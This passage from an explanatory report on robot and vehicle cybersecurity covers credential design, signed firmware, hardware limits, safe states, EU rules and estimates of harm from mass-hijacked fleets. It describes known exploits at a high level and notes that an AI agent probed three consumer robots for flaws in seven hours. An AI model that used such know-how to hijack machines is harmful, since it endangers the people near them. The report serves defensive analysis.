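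Separate credentials for each machine would have helped most with the Yarbo and Hookii mowers, where one password or login gave access to the whole fleet. They would also have made it much harder to turn the 2025 Unitree exploit into a worm.

Giving each machine its own digital certificate is not enough, however, if the certificate's permissions are too broad. Each Shark robot vacuum had its own certificate, but that certificate could also be used to command other vacuums in the same cloud region. Modern Robotics reports that a researcher known as tokay0 confirmed this on two vacuums he had bought. He then monitored one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those machines sent a reply linked to the command feature, but he did not take them over. SharkNinja had fixed the permissions in its cloud by 20 July 2026, so owners did not need to install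 anything.

Signed updates let a machine check that new firmware comes from its maker. They would have stopped the Jeep researchers at the second chip, unless the check had a flaw, as the Tesla gateway's did. Unitree and HOBOT robots need the same protection. Signing would not have stopped Triton, which changed firmware in working memory, or revealed a MuTRAP backdoor. It also makes the maker's signing key very valuable, because a thief could use it to sign firmware for every machine.

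Updates are still needed to deliver repairs. According to Modern Robotics, Unitree released G1 firmware on 1 September 2026 that reportedly blocks the UniBLEed attack, though Laflamme, who found the flaws, had not checked it.

Dividing a network protects it only as well as the device connecting the two sides blocks intruders. The Jeep's second chip, the Nissan Leaf's gateway and the Saudi plant's engineering workstation all let an intruder across. The G1 has no such division, since its Bluetooth and balance programs run on the same computer. A one-way link gives stronger protection and suits a plant that only needs to send measurements out, but it doesn't suit a car that receives instructions from an app.

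Buyers can also separate robots from the rest of their network. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, recommends this in *Hacking Embodied AI*, along with monitoring for data leaving the site. Separation would limit the damage from an intruder who came in through the office network, but it would not stop a Bluetooth attack, which reaches the robot directly.

These measures are all meant to keep intruders out. In *Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici also call for hard limits at the control level in case an intruder gets in anyway. They reviewed 89 studies and matched 39 attacks with 35 defences. They found concrete countermeasures for several attacks on sensors, but few tested ones for attacks through speech and other contact with people. They also scored three humanoids (Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit) on how well their defences cover the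 listed attacks, with results between 39.9% and 79.5%. These scores can guide spending on security but are of little use for judging how badly a robot could hurt someone.

### Stops, hardware limits and collision avoidance

A button that physically cuts the motors' power works whether the cause is a forged command, a planted backdoor or a design failure, but someone has to press it in time. If a person needs two seconds to reach the button, a mower at 1 m/s travels 2 m first. A robot arm at 1.5 m/s crosses a gap of half a metre in a third of a second, which is too fast for anyone to react. The button is most useful once a person is already trapped, or to prevent a second blow.

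Limits on speed and force apply from the start. Software limits have a poor record in these cases, since researchers removed both the Jeep's low-speed rule and the cheapest G1's block on certain movements. An intruder cannot edit a limit set by hardware, such as a motor's top speed at full voltage.

But hardware limits can conflict with each other and with the machine's job. For a motor of a given power,

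power = force × speed

so a maker who uses gears to cut a mower's top speed from 1 m/s to 0.33 m/s brings its kinetic energy down from 45 joules to 5, but may triple the force with which it can push. That would make it safer in a collision and more dangerous to someone already pinned under it, as the reporter was in the Yarbo test. A clutch that slips above a set force would solve the second problem. If it slipped at 150 newtons, though, a 90 kg mower could not climb a 20° slope, which takes 90 × 9.8 × sin 20° ≈ 300 newtons.

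Speed limits are even harder to apply to humanoids, because a robot that stumbles has to move its legs quickly to catch itself. A limit low enough to make a kick harmless would probably also make the robot fall more often.

Independent collision avoidance protects against the widest range of causes. Volvo's simulations suggest it might have saved Elaine Herzberg, and it would block the CHAI command to drive into the vehicle ahead. To work against an intruder with root access, it has to run on a separate computer with its own sensors, sit between the main controller and the motors, and accept no changes from the network. The intruder could tamper with a feature that runs on the main computer, like the G1's collision detection.

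The protective layer would not stop a robot from pouring bleach into a cup, and an attacker with the right laser can hide a pedestrian from a lidar. Makers also tend to test the layer under ordinary conditions. VicOne, which has its own testing to sell, told The Robot Report that the conditions an attack creates can fall outside conventional test plans. The mower standard's fault-by-fault test does have this gap. A maker could narrow it cheaply by injecting deliberately dangerous commands at the main controller's output and checking that the protective layer blocks them.

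### When stopping is dangerous

A machine should also have a safe state to enter when it can no longer rely on its commands or sensors, for example because a signature check fails or two sensors disagree. The Triconex controllers entered such a state when they detected an unexplained fault, and this is the only safeguard in these cases that demonstrably interrupted a hostile attack. For a mower or a factory arm, entering a safe state usually means stopping.

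A car is different. Suppose a self-driving car loses trust in its commands and stops in its lane on a motorway, just beyond a crest. The driver behind is travelling at 30 m/s and first sees it from 80 m away. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds uses up 45 m and leaves 35 m for braking. At 8 m/s², the second car hits the first at

√(30² − 2 × 8 × 35) ≈ 18 m/s

or about 66 km/h. It would be much safer to slow gradually with the hazard lights on and pull onto the hard shoulder. But this requires steering and a view of the road, so the car needs a second, simpler controller that an intruder in the first cannot reach.

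A powered exoskeleton has a similar problem on stairs. If the motors lock, the wearer may trip, and if they go limp, a wearer who depends on them may fall. For a fit hiker, the assistance should probably fade over a few seconds while the joints move freely. Someone with weak legs would need joints that resist bending, perhaps through a mechanical damper that works without power. A drone has to land, and a humanoid should sit or kneel, if possible, before its motors switch off.

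How much suspicion should trigger such a response depends on the machine. If p is the probability that somebody has hijacked it, stopping is the better choice when

p × harm from continuing while hijacked > harm from stopping

Stopping a mower harms almost nobody, so it should stop on even a slight suspicion of an attack. Suppose a car that stops in its lane has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious crash, and one that drives on while hijacked has a 1-in-10 chance. The car should then stop only if the probability p that it has been hijacked is above 0.001/0.1 = 1%. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice with false alarms and gave too little weight to the harm from continuing.

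An attacker can also trigger the safe state. Jamming a radio link could halt every robot in a hospital, so the people who depend on the robots need another way to get the work done.

### Legal duties and their dates

Cars have had binding cybersecurity rules the longest. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run an approved system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to report on attacks to the approval authority at least once a year. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it, and it does not cover older cars like the 2014 Jeep. It mostly prescribes a process, so a carmaker can comply and still leave a default password on a server.

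The EU's Machinery Regulation covers mowers, factory arms and most other machines that move. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Machines sold before then fall under a 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The most relevant new duty is protection against corruption, which the certification company Nemko summarises as meaning that connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation and that makers must secure control software against tampering. A new robot with Yarbo's original remote access would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

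The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how EU rules treat AI in machinery. It took effect on 27 July and postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It does not seem to have changed the Machinery Regulation's start date. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that the new regulation removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's technical obligations, so a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a second conformity assessment.

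In exchange, the European Commission may add safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these must reflect the AI Act's key obligations. Until the Commission adds them, a learned policy that controls a robot arm will face fewer requirements than the AI Act originally set out, though the general duty to make the machine safe will still apply.

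The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties are already in force, and its main obligations for connected products follow in December 2027. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced non-binding guidance that clarifies, among other things, when remote data processing falls under the act. This matters for fleets because Yarbo's and Shark's worst errors were partly or wholly in the cloud. A mower that goes on sale in spring 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rule on protection against corruption several months before its maker must meet the act's main obligations.

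The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on contact force and pressure. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it does not cover robotic mowers or humanoids used in homes.

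### Could someone hijack many machines at once?

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger discuss malware that turns hardware against people. Parts of this scenario have already happened on a small scale. In the October 2026 attack on French shops' refrigeration, the authorities counted about one fire for every 47 shops.

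Shared software makes the first step cheap. An intruder who had found the Shark flaw before July 2026 could have tried to command hundreds of thousands of machines. The number of injuries would depend on what the machines could do in the first few minutes:

injuries ≈ machines reached × share in a position to hurt someone × share that do so before anyone intervenes

If 1% of 11,000 yard robots had a person within reach at the moment of an attack, and one in ten of those people could not get away, the attack would cause 11 injuries. If perhaps 5% of the 1.4 million vehicles in the Jeep recall were moving at that moment, and a sudden command caused an injury in 1% of those 70,000, there would be 700 injuries. Each assumed share could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the estimate for cars is much higher because they already carry people at speed, so an attacker would not need to steer them at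 anyone.

Range and battery life limit what slower machines could do after the initial surprise. A humanoid walking at 2 m/s with a two-hour battery could cover at most 14 km, and a locked door would stop many much sooner. A mower rarely leaves a fenced garden. Hijacked machines would also depend on people for repairs and electricity, so an attack could hardly continue for weeks against a population that was trying to stop it.

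People could also respond centrally. A mobile carrier can block an attack, as Sprint did for the Jeep, and a maker can shut off its own servers in minutes if someone is on duty and recognises the attack. Neither step would stop malicious software already running inside the machines. Recorded Future advises companies to plan for taking a whole fleet offline, which would be disruptive in a factory and could be dangerous in a hospital that relied on robots.

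The variety of makes and models has so far strongly limited attacks, since an exploit for a Yarbo doesn't work on a Jeep. This limit may be weakening. If a specialist needs a week for each make, 50 makes take about a year. An AI agent examined three consumer robots in seven hours, and at that pace 50 makes would take about five days (50 × 7/3 ≈ 117 hours). That pace probably applies only to badly protected machines, and the attacker would still need a way to reach them all.

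Recorded Future considers a major incident involving robots "almost certain" within the next decade. The company profits from concern about such attacks, but its forecast is easy to believe because its definition includes a long factory shutdown and industrial espionage as well as injury. Today's robots are too few, too slow and too dependent on people to cause a global catastrophe. A simultaneous attack on cars would be terrible, but it would largely end once drivers stopped using them.

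This could change if robots become as common as cars. Recorded Future cites a Bank of America estimate of up to three billion humanoids by 2060. If one company's software ran a tenth of them, a single stolen signing key could expose 300 million machines, many of them in rooms where people sleep.
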